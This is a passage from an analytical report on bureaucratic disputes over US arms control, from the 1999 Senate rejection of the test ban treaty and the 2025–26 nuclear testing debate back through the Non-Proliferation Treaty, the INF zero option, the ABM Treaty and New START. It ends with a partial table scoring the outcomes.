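| Medium-range missiles (1987) | 23 | 9 |
| Long-range nuclear weapons (1991) | 19 | 5 |
| Test ban (1999) | 3 | 3 |

At the hearings, Defense Secretary William Cohen and General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the treaty. They said the safeguards Clinton had announced in 1995 would let the United States withdraw if an essential warhead failed, and that any tests too small to detect would not matter militarily. Schlesinger replied that confidence in the warheads would inevitably decline without tests.

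The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories testified on October 7 that the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that nobody could guarantee the success of stockpile stewardship, the program for maintaining warheads without tests. When Senator Carl Levin pressed them, they said they supported the treaty as long as Congress fully funded the program and adopted the safeguards. The next day they said in a joint statement that they were confident the program would work. But opponents were already quoting their doubts, and by that evening four influential Republicans whom the White House needed had said they would vote no.

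The Arms Control Association suspects that the directors stressed the difficulties partly to protect their budgets. That is plausible, since they had made their support for the test ban conditional on funding from the start. But they also could not honestly have promised that every warhead would work decades later.

Both parties soon realized that the treaty would lose. Lott offered to postpone the vote if Clinton would request the delay and promise not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton requested the delay in writing but would not make the promise. Kimball (1999), in *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*, writes that Clinton refused because the White House thought events abroad might make ratification urgent, and because a promise to drop the treaty might have weakened the legal basis for observing it in the meantime.

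On October 12, 62 senators signed a letter in favor of delaying the vote. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, offered not to reschedule it unless the international situation changed unexpectedly, and Lott tentatively agreed. But all 100 senators had to consent to a new schedule, and Helms, Kyl and a few others refused. The Democrats then tried a procedural motion that needed only a simple majority. Lott opposed it, and it failed 55 to 45.

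### The case against the treaty

A week before the vote, Spring (1999) set out the opponents' arguments in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. He wrote that seismic monitors could not detect very small explosions, and that even if they detected a violation, Russia or China could veto any punishment in the UN Security Council.

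Most of Spring's argument was about the reliability of American warheads. These have thousands of parts, and the Energy Department had aimed for them to work at least 99 percent of the time. By 1987, a third of all warhead types had needed tests after entering service, and in three quarters of those cases the tests had revealed the problem. Plutonium also changes as it ages, in ways scientists did not fully understand. The number of warhead types was shrinking, from 30 in 1985 to nine in 2000, so a hidden fault in one type could disable a large part of the arsenal. Spring concluded that the United States would eventually have to retire its old warheads and would have no tested designs to replace them.

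The treaty's supporters answered with a 1996 study by the three laboratories. Between 1958 and 1993, engineers recorded about 830 defects in stockpiled weapons, and nuclear tests revealed fewer than 1 percent of them. Only one of the 387 tests since 1970 detected a flaw caused by age. Inspectors found such flaws by taking warheads apart.

Both sets of figures can be right. Spring's were for warhead types, including some whose designs had never worked properly, while the laboratories counted individual defects. Nearly all the weapons in which tests had revealed faults had also left the stockpile. The 1996 study is therefore good evidence that engineers can maintain proven designs without testing them. It provides little evidence about new designs, and the director of the Los Alamos laboratory had acknowledged that he would not certify a new design of the current type without a test. The main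 disagreement was about whether the United States would ever need new designs.

Spring also doubted that any president would use the right to withdraw from the test ban. His best example was the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, which the United States had kept observing after catching the Soviet Union in a violation, and even after the Soviet Union ceased to exist. This argument became much weaker in 2002, when George W. Bush withdrew from that treaty.

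### How two later reviews answered the objections

After the defeat, Clinton asked General John Shalikashvili, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to review the senators' concerns. Shalikashvili reported in January 2001 that the arsenal could stay safe and reliable indefinitely if future presidents and Congresses paid for the necessary work. Some senators had disliked a permanent ban, so he proposed that the administration and the Senate review the treaty together every ten years. He also recommended keeping the moratorium on testing.

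Spring (2001), in *The Shalikashvili Report on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, replied that joint reviews would not remove the political pressure to keep the treaty. Spring argued that if Shalikashvili thought testing would do too much diplomatic damage under a voluntary moratorium, officials would find testing even harder to justify under a treaty and might be tempted to hide faults in the warheads. This worry is reasonable for political appointees, but it applies less to the laboratory directors, who advise on the annual certification of the warheads and can expect more money if they report problems.

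Shalikashvili had also asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the technical questions. It published a study in 2002 and another, which the Obama administration had requested, in 2012. The 2012 committee reached these conclusions, according to Corden, who favored ratification:

- **Reliability:** The United States could maintain its warheads without tests if it kept paying for the staff and facilities. The 2002 study had urged caution about changing a warhead's nuclear parts. Ten years later, better computer models and experiments had made the scientists more willing to consider replacing or reusing parts, within the range of designs already tested.
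- **Detection:** Monitoring had improved more than the 2002 study expected. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but would still have to keep it below one kiloton to hold the risk of detection to 10 percent.
- **Cheating:** Russia and China would probably not deploy a really new type of strategic weapon without several tests of many kilotons each, which monitors should detect. Smaller secret tests might help them somewhat, but the United States could respond without testing.

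The committee did not say whether the Senate should approve the treaty. It answered most of Spring's claims about aging warheads, but agreed with him that a completely new type might require tests, and the United States would then have to withdraw from the treaty. Bush never asked the Senate to reconsider. Obama said he would, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

### Could the treaty have passed?

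Kimball, who had campaigned for the treaty, blamed Republican hostility to Clinton and the White House's failure to prepare. He suspected that the president's affair with Monica Lewinsky influenced many senators' votes more than nuclear testing did. Lott said the vote was entirely about the treaty's substance.

The roll call looks partisan, but senators who voted with their party may also have had real doubts about the treaty. Only four of the 54 Republicans voted yes, and no Democrat voted no, although Robert Byrd of West Virginia voted "present". Public opinion seems to have had little influence, since a poll that June found 82 percent support, including 80 percent among Republicans. Six former defense secretaries opposed the treaty, and Richard Lugar, a Republican with a long interest in arms control, objected to the treaty itself as well as to the rushed debate.

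Better preparation would have helped, though perhaps not enough. Even with every Democrat's vote, Clinton needed 22 Republicans. Only 17 were willing even to postpone the vote, and some of those, including Lugar, had already decided to vote no. A delay could have saved the treaty from defeat in 1999, but it would not have supplied the missing votes. The White House needed to start in 1997, when most senators were still undecided, and to offer them conditions of their own. Even then, it would have had to persuade Republicans whose leaders saw the treaty as a way to beat Clinton.

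Doubts about verification and reliability probably mattered most among undecided Republicans. Few senators knew much about warheads, as Lugar himself said. When experienced former officials disagreed with serving ones, a senator who wanted to follow the party had a respectable reason to do so.

### Why the moratorium outlived the defeat

Within hours of the vote, Clinton said the United States would continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. No law required this any longer. The ban Congress passed in 1992 would lapse if another country tested, and India and Pakistan both did in 1998. Since then the moratorium has been a policy that each president can keep or end.

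Presidents kept the testing moratorium mainly because the people responsible for the warheads did not ask for tests. Many of the treaty's opponents wanted to preserve the right to test but saw no immediate reason to use it. George W. Bush, then running for president, opposed the treaty and supported the moratorium. Even Spring wrote in 2001 that the United States had no need to test at the time.

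The United States would also lose an advantage if all countries resumed testing. It had carried out far more tests than China and had better computers for using the results. The Congressional Research Service reports that Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argued in 2025 that new American tests would let Russia and China catch up. Officials in the first Trump administration discussed a test in 2020. Some supporters thought it would help in arms talks with Russia and China, but no test took place.

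### Trump's instruction of October 2025

On October 29, 2025, just before meeting Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump announced on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programs. He wrote that the process would begin immediately. But PBS pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, runs nuclear tests.

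It was also unclear what Trump meant by testing. He could have meant missile tests, which the United States could conduct without breaking the moratorium. Russia had just announced tests of two new delivery systems, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026). He could also have meant more of the "subcritical" plutonium experiments that the test ban allows. Or he could have meant nuclear explosions, either very small ones, which the State Department had accused Russia of conducting since 2019, or full underground tests like those before 1992.

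Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose the mildest interpretation, telling Fox News that these were "systems tests" and "not nuclear explosions", as quoted in Defense Daily's *Trump*. But when a *60 Minutes* interviewer asked Trump about underground detonations, he said the United States would test "like other countries do, yes", according to The Washington Times (2025).

Lewis and Stein (2025), two arms-control specialists, noted in their podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that statements by Defense Secretary Hegseth and the vice president had not explained the order either. Vice Admiral Richard Correll, Trump's nominee to command the nuclear forces, told senators the day after the announcement that it did not necessarily mean detonating a weapon. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that he was "absolutely confident" in the arsenal's reliability.

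The State Department took a harder line. On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test in June 2020 and preparing for others with yields of several hundred tons. He raised Trump's order just before making the accusation. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) described it as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its CTBT obligations. Later that month, his colleague Christopher Yeaw said the United States would not remain at an "intolerable disadvantage", according to IANS's *US accuses China of yield-producing nuclear test, warns of 'intolerable disadvantage'*. China denied the test and called the accusation an excuse for American tests.

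Independent monitors could not settle the question. The treaty's monitoring organization had detected two tiny tremors, twelve seconds apart, near the time of the alleged test. Its director said the system could detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far smaller. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found one signal consistent with either an explosion or an earthquake.

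DiNanno said China had muffled the explosion in a cavity. The 2012 Academy study estimated that a cavity in hard rock like that at China's test site can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-ton test might then look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The dispute supports the 1999 opponents' argument that small tests can escape detection. But the treaty would also let inspectors visit a suspicious site once it enters into force, which requires ratification by the United States and other countries.

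### Who wants a test in 2026?

At a Senate hearing, DiNanno said the administration was still assessing how to carry out Trump's order, and he did not rule out full-scale underground explosions. Two days later Correll, by then an admiral and the commander of the nuclear forces, endorsed the Pentagon and Energy Department's finding that the arsenal did not need such explosions, according to Landay's *Commander heading US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*.

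In May, Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada, where the tests would take place, questioned the Energy Department's leaders before the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Wright told her that warhead reliability did not require explosive testing, but that the president might have other reasons to test. Brandon Williams, who runs the department's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), agreed on the technical question and added that testing had a "geopolitical" side. A year earlier, at his confirmation hearing, Williams had said he would not advise a test.

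In 1995 the State Department reportedly opposed the Pentagon's request to allow 500-ton explosions. In 2026 State's top arms-control official, DiNanno, was keeping open an option that Correll, the commander of the nuclear forces, saw no need for. This difference does not prove there was a dispute, because DiNanno was describing the administration's policy while Correll was answering a narrower question about military need. No department is on record as opposing Trump's order, so it does not yet count as a win or a loss for State or the Pentagon.

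The case for testing is now more about rivals than aging warheads. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) cites six State Department reports, four of them issued under Biden, of secret Russian and Chinese tests. Jill Hruby, who ran the NNSA under Biden, believes that very small tests would provide some additional information but aren't needed to maintain the stockpile, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). If Russia and China are benefiting from secret tests, American tests would not end that benefit and might encourage them to carry out larger tests openly.

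*The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported that the administration had taken no active steps toward an explosive nuclear test by September 2026, although the association's director believed the White House was still exploring the idea. On September 30, the NNSA (2026) set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was pressing China to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites. Such visits might help settle accusations like DiNanno's if they included the test sites.

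### What the Joint Chiefs' support could not do

Clinton's safeguards and the laboratories' budget had answered the concerns of the military and the weapons scientists, but Republican senators had taken no part in that bargain and had little reason to feel bound by it. Because the Joint Chiefs had endorsed the test ban, its opponents had no serving generals as witnesses. They turned to former defense secretaries instead, and could also quote the laboratory directors' doubts.

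An arms-control official who wins over the Joint Chiefs removes a treaty's most dangerous opponent but still needs 67 Senate votes. The White House spent years negotiating the test ban with its own departments and other governments, but campaigned seriously for it in the Senate for less than two weeks.

The defeat did not lead to new American tests, and American ratification alone would not have brought the treaty into force. Seven other countries whose ratification is required have not ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. But the Senate's vote left the American moratorium on testing dependent on each president's choice. The moratorium has lasted through five changes of party in the White House, but Trump could still end it without asking the Senate.

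## What happened in other arms-control disputes?

Landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear testing are too few cases to show how often the arms-control side prevails. Seven more cases, from the 1960s to 2010, cover a wider range of weapons and presidents. In some of them the Pentagon supported the treaty, so they count as agreement between the departments, not as wins for State.

### The Nonproliferation Treaty

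In *Oral History Interview with Thomas Graham* (Onderco, 2017), Graham claimed that William Foster, ACDA's director in the 1960s, was the only official who argued for negotiating the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Graham said President Johnson was persuaded "by him, and him alone". But Graham joined ACDA in 1970, two years after the signing, so he was presumably repeating what colleagues had told him.

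Better evidence comes from the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a formerly secret official history based on memos between agencies. Foster was often outnumbered, but he sometimes had support.

His main obstacle was the multilateral force, a planned NATO nuclear force that members would own jointly. It would have given West Germany a share in nuclear defense without a bomb of its own. The Soviet Union refused to sign any treaty that allowed it. In April 1964 Johnson decided to keep pursuing the force and try to finish negotiations on it by the end of the year.

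That May Foster suggested a way around the problem, a treaty that would forbid countries without nuclear weapons to make them. If India, Israel or Sweden built a bomb, he argued, West Germany would no longer be content with a share in another country's. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wondered whether the Senate would approve a treaty that China had not joined, and the other cabinet-level officials turned Foster down. Foster tried again in August, warning of a world with ten nuclear powers and later twenty. State officials replied that the assurances he wanted to give Moscow would damage relations with West Germany. The Joint Chiefs thought the timing was wrong, mainly because talks on the force had reached a critical stage.

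China tested its first bomb that October. At a meeting the next month, Rusk asked whether the United States should keep opposing the spread of nuclear weapons at all, and suggested that it might sometimes be desirable for Japan and India to have their own. He eventually agreed that the policy should continue.

Foster gained an important ally in December 1964, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wrote that he supported "intensified efforts" to negotiate an agreement. The Joint Chiefs had objected to such efforts eight days earlier. Graham was therefore wrong to describe the whole Pentagon as opposed, at least after McNamara stated his support.

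State's European bureau was harder to persuade. In July 1965 ACDA wanted a cable to the American mission to NATO to warn that Washington was reviewing its policy and might change it. The bureau removed the warning without telling ACDA. When ACDA's deputy director, Adrian Fisher, protested to Rusk, a bureau official answered that ACDA should have gone to the secretary or the White House earlier if it felt so strongly.

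By the summer of 1966 the resistance was weakening. The Joint Chiefs had concluded that NATO had no current military need for more nuclear sharing. Rusk drafted a treaty that would have banned "physical access" to nuclear weapons by countries without them. Fisher had to point out that this would prohibit an arrangement Washington intended to keep, in which allied troops transported American warheads and attached them to their own planes and missiles. Fisher then offered the Soviet negotiator a simpler text, which he described as a personal idea. Under it, the nuclear powers would promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to countries without them, and not to "assist, encourage, or induce" those countries to acquire any.

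In late September Foster and his Soviet counterpart tentatively agreed on a draft that ruled out the multilateral force in the form previously planned. The State Department was divided. Its legal adviser thought Fisher's simpler text was compatible with the nuclear-sharing plans still under discussion, but the European bureau called the text a radical departure. The September draft met immediate opposition in Washington, and according to the U.S. Department of State history, "ACDA lost the argument". Rusk reported that Johnson would not sign a treaty that required the United States to act as if it had no alliance.

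The defeat did not last. A few days earlier, to avoid singling out NATO or West Germany, the negotiators had come up with a ban on transfers "to any recipient whatsoever". Those words are in the final treaty, along with Fisher's "assist, encourage, or induce". They rule out a jointly owned nuclear force without mentioning one. G. William Moser, an ACDA official who later reviewed the chronology, found that on October 18 Rusk put off consulting the West Germans until he was sure the Soviets were "serious" about the new language.

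The Joint Chiefs won on one issue. In 1965 Foster proposed that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons against treaty members that had none, unless another nuclear power was involved in the aggression. The chiefs objected that this would limit American strategy and encourage demands for a general ban on using nuclear weapons, and the treaty contains no such promise. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* reports that officials were still debating a separate declaration on this as the treaty talks ended. On inspections, the chiefs and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a stricter treaty than ACDA thought the allies would accept. The final treaty made inspections compulsory for members without nuclear weapons.

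The treaty counts as a win for the arms-control side because State and the Joint Chiefs had both opposed making it a priority. But Foster needed more than two years, and he had McNamara's support for most of that time. The Senate also helped when 56 senators introduced a resolution in January 1966 endorsing the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the full Senate passed it unanimously that May. Johnson also had less to give up by late 1966, since the multilateral force had too little support in Europe to go ahead.

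The win has lasted, and members made the treaty permanent in 1995 after a campaign that Graham led for ACDA. He recalled visiting about 57 countries to ask for their votes. To reach Nelson Mandela, he drafted a letter for Colin Powell, who had retired as chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Every agency had to approve the letter, but because it came from Powell, only the White House dared to change it.

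### Carter's arms-sales talks

President Carter took office wanting to limit nuclear weapons and sales of non-nuclear ones. In May 1977 he announced that the United States would treat arms sales as an exceptional tool of foreign policy. Other suppliers could fill any gap this left, so his administration also opened talks with the Soviet Union on conventional arms transfers, meaning sales and gifts of non-nuclear weapons. Leslie Gelb, who headed State's political-military bureau, led the American delegation, with an ACDA official as a deputy.

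The two sides held four rounds of talks over twelve months and made enough progress that officials in both countries expected an agreement. They then disagreed over which regions to discuss. The Americans proposed Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, where neither side had much to lose. The Soviets wanted to include Iran, South Korea and China. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was about to establish full diplomatic relations with China and did not want American officials discussing arms for China with Moscow.

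Gelb and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wanted the delegation to at least listen to the Soviets. Brzezinski wanted it to refuse, and Carter agreed. The fourth round, in Mexico City in December 1978, ended abruptly, and the talks never resumed. Much of what is known about the argument comes from memoirs and later interviews with participants, so the motives are less certain than the result.

State lost this dispute, though more because of Brzezinski than the Pentagon. Reagan replaced Carter's policy of restraint in American arms sales within six months of taking office.

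The Carter administration also negotiated SALT II, the 1979 agreement with Moscow to limit long-range nuclear weapons, with the unanimous support of the Joint Chiefs. *Forced Conversion* (Mini, 2010), a dissertation on Carter and the military, describes this as one of the best examples of the chiefs' willingness to compromise with their civilian superiors. SALT II is therefore a case of agreement with the Pentagon rather than a win over it. Despite the chiefs' support, the Senate never voted on the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

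Carter's first meeting with the chiefs had gone much worse. In December 1976, before taking office, he asked how long it would take to cut the nuclear arsenal to about 200 missiles, when the United States had more than 1,600 on land and at sea. General George Brown, the chairman, was speechless. Harold Brown, the incoming defense secretary, warned of a "fundamental risk," but Carter still asked for a study.

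Some of the officers leaked the exchange to members of Congress within hours, and two newspaper columns soon described it. Vance concluded from the chiefs' silence that they favored the cuts, but Carter never came close to making them. Mini takes much of this scene from a book with anonymous sources, though a Pentagon civilian who was there confirmed it.

### The zero option

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three nuclear warheads that could strike anywhere in Europe. In December 1979 NATO agreed on a "two-track" response, in which the United States would station 572 missiles of similar range in Europe and try to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. When Reagan took office in 1981, Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon civilian, and his superior, Fred Iklé, considered NATO's decision a mistake.

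*Tainted Victory* (Mclean 1992), a student paper at the National War College, describes how State and the Pentagon fought over the negotiating track. It relies heavily on a book by the journalist Strobe Talbott and on the memoirs of Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, and Paul Nitze, Reagan's negotiator. Haig and Nitze both had their own conduct to defend.

State won the first two arguments. When British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher visited Washington early in 1981, Lawrence Eagleburger, who headed State's European bureau, arranged for Reagan's remarks to endorse NATO's decision, which made it hard for the Pentagon to abandon. Defense officials then insisted on a long "work program" before any talks. Haig called it the oldest stalling tactic in the book, appealed to Reagan personally and got a commitment to start talks that year.

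He lost the argument over what to propose. Civilian officials at the Pentagon wanted a "zero option", under which neither side would have any of these missiles. The Soviets would have to scrap missiles they had already deployed, in return for the Americans giving up missiles still in development. Perle and his colleagues expected the Soviets to refuse, which would prolong the talks while keeping European governments content.

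Haig told Reagan that the proposal was not negotiable and that he would have to change it within a year. He also thought success would be dangerous, because removing the American missiles would make Europeans doubt that the United States would defend them. State preferred "zero-plus", an equal limit somewhere above zero. The Joint Chiefs leaned toward State's version until Perle threatened to reopen the question of limits on aircraft, which they badly wanted to keep out of the talks. The Chiefs then sided with Perle, and Reagan chose a limit of zero.

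The Soviets refused, as expected. In the summer of 1982, Nitze and the Soviet negotiator took a walk in the woods and agreed to recommend a compromise. Each side could have 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would give up the Pershing II, the faster of its two new missiles. Perle argued successfully against it in Washington. Richard Burt, State's main official on the subject, did not like it much either, and Moscow did not support it.

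Nitze worked for ACDA, and the compromise might have had a better reception if ACDA and State had been talking to each other. The White House had chosen ACDA's director, Eugene Rostow, partly as a check on Haig, whom it suspected of being soft on arms control. After the walk, Rostow was the only senior official Nitze telephoned. ACDA's independence helped the arms-control side in the 1960s and in 1993 but weakened it here.

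The Soviets walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles reached Germany. By the time they returned in March 1985, George Shultz had replaced Haig and moved Nitze to an office near his own, and State now ran the negotiation. The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, began accepting the American demands, to the dismay of some allied governments that had risked their survival to host the missiles. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987 and then destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

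In 1981 the Pentagon prevailed over State with a proposal that limited weapons more strictly than State's own. Neither department expected Moscow to accept it, but Moscow eventually did. Pentagon officials had proposed the central term of the resulting INF Treaty, so the treaty was not a victory for State over the Pentagon. Late in the talks, State won a smaller dispute when Reagan overruled conservatives in his administration and included cruise missiles with conventional warheads in the treaty. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the first Trump administration withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

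### How to read the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to small defenses against each other's nuclear missiles. It banned the development, testing and deployment of defenses based in space, at sea, in the air or on land vehicles. In 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program that might eventually put such defenses in space. His officials then had to decide which tests the treaty allowed.

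At an interagency meeting in September 1985, Perle presented a new, "broad" interpretation of the treaty. Under this reading, the treaty's ban covered only the kinds of technology that existed in 1972, so the United States could test newer kinds in space. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, also championed it, and Shultz accepted it. Graham, then ACDA's general counsel, told Perle he was wrong and over the next sixteen months wrote five memos arguing that the new reading contradicted the treaty's text, the record of the negotiations and both countries' later conduct.

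The American Lawyer's *Battling The Bomb*, a 1993 profile of Graham, is based largely on his own account. He said he was the only government official who defended the traditional reading, but the article also mentions a senior Defense Department lawyer who agreed with him and whose memo the Pentagon suppressed. Two others support parts of his story. John Rhinelander, formerly the legal adviser to the delegation that negotiated the treaty, remembered accusations of disloyalty and investigations by inspectors general. Kenneth Adelman, Graham's boss, recalled a meeting with Reagan at which Shultz accused Graham of leaking a memo. Adelman said he demanded proof and Shultz had none. Shultz later said he did not remember the incident.

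State endorsed the new, broad reading but was more cautious about acting on it. After an outcry from allies and Congress in October 1985, Reagan declared the broad reading legally justified but kept the program within the narrow one, a compromise that Shultz had sought. Early in 1987 the Pentagon pressed Reagan to commit himself in principle to deploying defenses in space, but Graham's objections helped prevent the commitment, according to The American Lawyer. Later that year Congress blocked any test that went beyond the narrow reading.

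In July 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow interpretation of the ABM Treaty. Graham wrote to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the ban applied "without regard to the technology utilized" (quoted in Malamud, 1993, *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*). No agency is known to have fought this change, which came with a new president.

The arms-control side partly won its dispute in the Reagan years. Reagan rejected its legal argument but in practice observed the limit it was defending, which lasted as long as the treaty did. Congress deserves at least as much credit as Graham. Shultz backed the Pentagon's lawyers on what the treaty allowed but resisted its policy officials on what to do about it.

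### Did State have too much influence?

Conservatives who followed these disputes thought State was winning too many of them. *The State Department and Arms Control* (Lind 1989) made this case to the incoming Bush administration for the Heritage Foundation. Lind and coauthor Baker Spring, who wrote against the test ban ten years later, argued that State had more influence over arms control than the Pentagon, ACDA or even the NSC staff, and that it used this influence to soften American positions for the sake of good relations with Moscow and the allies.

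Part of Lind and Spring's explanation was that State could have many votes on the interagency committees. Several of its bureaus worked on arms control and each wanted a seat, so half the voting members at a meeting might come from State. State could also encourage allied governments to protest against a policy it disliked, then report their protests to the president as a reason to change it. Lind and Spring accused State of doing this whenever Reagan considered ending American compliance with SALT II. They also suspected State of using scientists as a back channel to the Soviets to test ideas that Reagan had already rejected, but they offered little proof.

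The Heritage paper's best example was a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. In 1988 every agency agreed that its location violated the ABM Treaty. The Pentagon's civilian leaders wanted to call it a "material breach", serious enough to release the United States from the treaty. State wanted to keep pressing Moscow to comply, and it prevailed. In autumn 1989, a few months after the paper appeared, the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. State's patience seems to have done the United States little harm.

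The Joint Chiefs agreed with State about the radar. They also supported State against the defense secretary on complying with SALT II, and on negotiating with Moscow over which missile-defense tests to permit in space. The complaint is therefore good evidence that State could beat the Pentagon's civilians when the military was on its side, but little evidence of how State fared against a united Pentagon. State sometimes lost even with the chiefs' support, as it did when Reagan stopped observing the SALT II limits in 1986.

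The paper also leaves out the fight over the ABM Treaty's meaning, in which Shultz and his legal adviser sided with Perle. But Mclean, who was not waging a similar campaign, also found that State dominated the talks on intermediate-range missiles after 1985. Anyone who reads only Graham's recollections would think that State never stood up to the Pentagon, which is wrong for Reagan's second term.

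Lind and Spring, writing for a conservative foundation, wanted the Pentagon to have a new arms-control office and NSC staff to chair every committee, with one State official on each. To weaken the diplomats, they also proposed strengthening the arms-control agency, ACDA, by giving it the arms-control work of State's political-military bureau.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the end of ACDA

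The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and provides for inspections to verify compliance. President George H. W. Bush's administration signed it in January 1993, and President Clinton asked the Senate to approve it. The Joint Chiefs endorsed it. They had little to lose, because a 1985 law already required the United States to destroy its stockpile, and the treaty would oblige other countries to destroy theirs.

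State and the Pentagon agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention as a whole. The agencies argued mainly about details, including a long dispute over riot-control agents such as tear gas. The Senate settled that dispute in April 1997, when it approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 and required the president to keep a 1975 order that lets American forces use these agents for some defensive purposes, such as controlling rioting prisoners of war. The United States is still a member of the treaty and finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023.

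Clinton had to make a concession to win approval. Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to merge ACDA into the State Department, and Clinton announced a plan to do so a week before the vote. Graham told Onderco that Helms had used "blackmail". That is one man's judgment, and his 27 years at the agency may have biased him, but the timing supports his account.

State had itself wanted to absorb ACDA. A department report suggested the merger in the last months of the Bush administration, and Clinton's appointees at State took up the idea in 1993, saying it would save more than $20 million a year. Graham replied that diplomats naturally put their immediate goals ahead of arms control, and that objections from inside State would never reach the president. According to The American Lawyer, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and powerful members of Congress took his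 side. Secretary of State Warren Christopher gave up the merger that June and agreed to support new powers for ACDA.

Oddly, the Pentagon defended ACDA, whose job was to argue with it, in the same months that ACDA was opposing it over nuclear tests. Perhaps the Pentagon preferred a small, separate opponent to a larger State Department. But at a Senate hearing that July, according to Malamud, Senator Paul Simon complained that ACDA had largely been a component of the Pentagon. He wanted to give ACDA the power to block exports of sensitive technology, but both Graham and the State Department opposed the idea.

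### Leaving the ABM Treaty

George W. Bush had campaigned in 2000 on building a national missile defense, which the ABM Treaty prohibited. His defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, wanted to leave the treaty so that the Pentagon could test and build freely. According to press reports at the time, Secretary of State Colin Powell wanted to keep working with Russia on an arrangement that would permit the tests. But John Bolton, State's under secretary for arms control, was as eager to leave as Rumsfeld. With ACDA gone, no separate agency could defend the treaty.

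Talks with Moscow during 2001 produced no such arrangement. On December 13 Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required, and the United States left in June 2002. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but continued to cooperate with Washington. Bush did not ask the Senate for permission, so the two-thirds vote needed to join a treaty did not protect this one from withdrawal.

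Powell lost the dispute over withdrawing from the ABM Treaty, though the evidence for this is weaker than in most of the other cases. Reporters described his position more often than he did, and he defended the withdrawal once Bush had decided. He also seems to have argued mainly about how and when to abandon the treaty's limits, not whether to keep them permanently. No later president has tried to restore the treaty.

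### New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. State's arms-control bureau led the negotiations, and the Pentagon wanted the treaty too. Defense Secretary Robert Gates, whom Obama had kept on from the Bush administration, and Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, urged the Senate to approve it. The treaty left the military with the forces it thought it needed and gave it regular information about Russia's forces through inspections and data exchanges.

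Obama also promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the nuclear weapons laboratories and factories, much as Clinton had funded stockpile stewardship to win support for the test ban. This time some Republican senators joined the bargain, and the Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26 in December 2010. State and the Pentagon again agreed, and the opponents State had to persuade were in the Senate.

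*Armed for Arms Control?* compares ACDA's part in the Cold War strategic arms talks with the part its successors at State played in New START, which was signed eleven years after ACDA was abolished. The dissertation concludes that small, specialized agencies generally struggle to influence major decisions, whatever their legal powers. It finds that expertise, the director's relationships with other senior officials, and the president's confidence matter more than those powers. It recommends that future administrations recruit respected experts instead of reorganizing departments.

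Foster's experience in the 1960s mostly supports the idea that arms-control officials need powerful allies to influence policy. He had a seat at every meeting but made little progress until McNamara and Johnson came to agree with him. The 1993 decision on nuclear tests fits the idea less well, because Graham was only an acting director with few powerful allies, yet his dissent still influenced the outcome. New START doesn't test the idea, because State and the Pentagon agreed on the treaty.

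New START stayed in force through three changes of party in the White House. President Biden extended it in 2021 for five years, the longest extension it allowed, and it expired in February 2026.

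## How often did the arms-control side prevail, and why?

Of the seventeen disputes with enough evidence to score, the arms-control side won six, won part of what it wanted in three, and lost eight. The table has one row for each decision that a president made or avoided. A gain "lasted" if it survived the next change of party in the White House.

| Year | Limit sought | State | ACDA or another ally | Pentagon | President's decision | Final outcome | Lasted? |
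|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Ban on nuclear tests | Uninterested | White House staff, defense secretary: for | Joint Chiefs: against | Partial win | Treaty allows underground tests | Yes |
| 1964–68 | Treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons | Mostly against at first | ACDA, later the defense secretary: for | Joint Chiefs: against at first | Win | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes |
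| 1965–68 | Promise not to use nuclear weapons on treaty members without them | Unknown | ACDA: for | Joint Chiefs: against | Loss | Treaty has no such promise | – |
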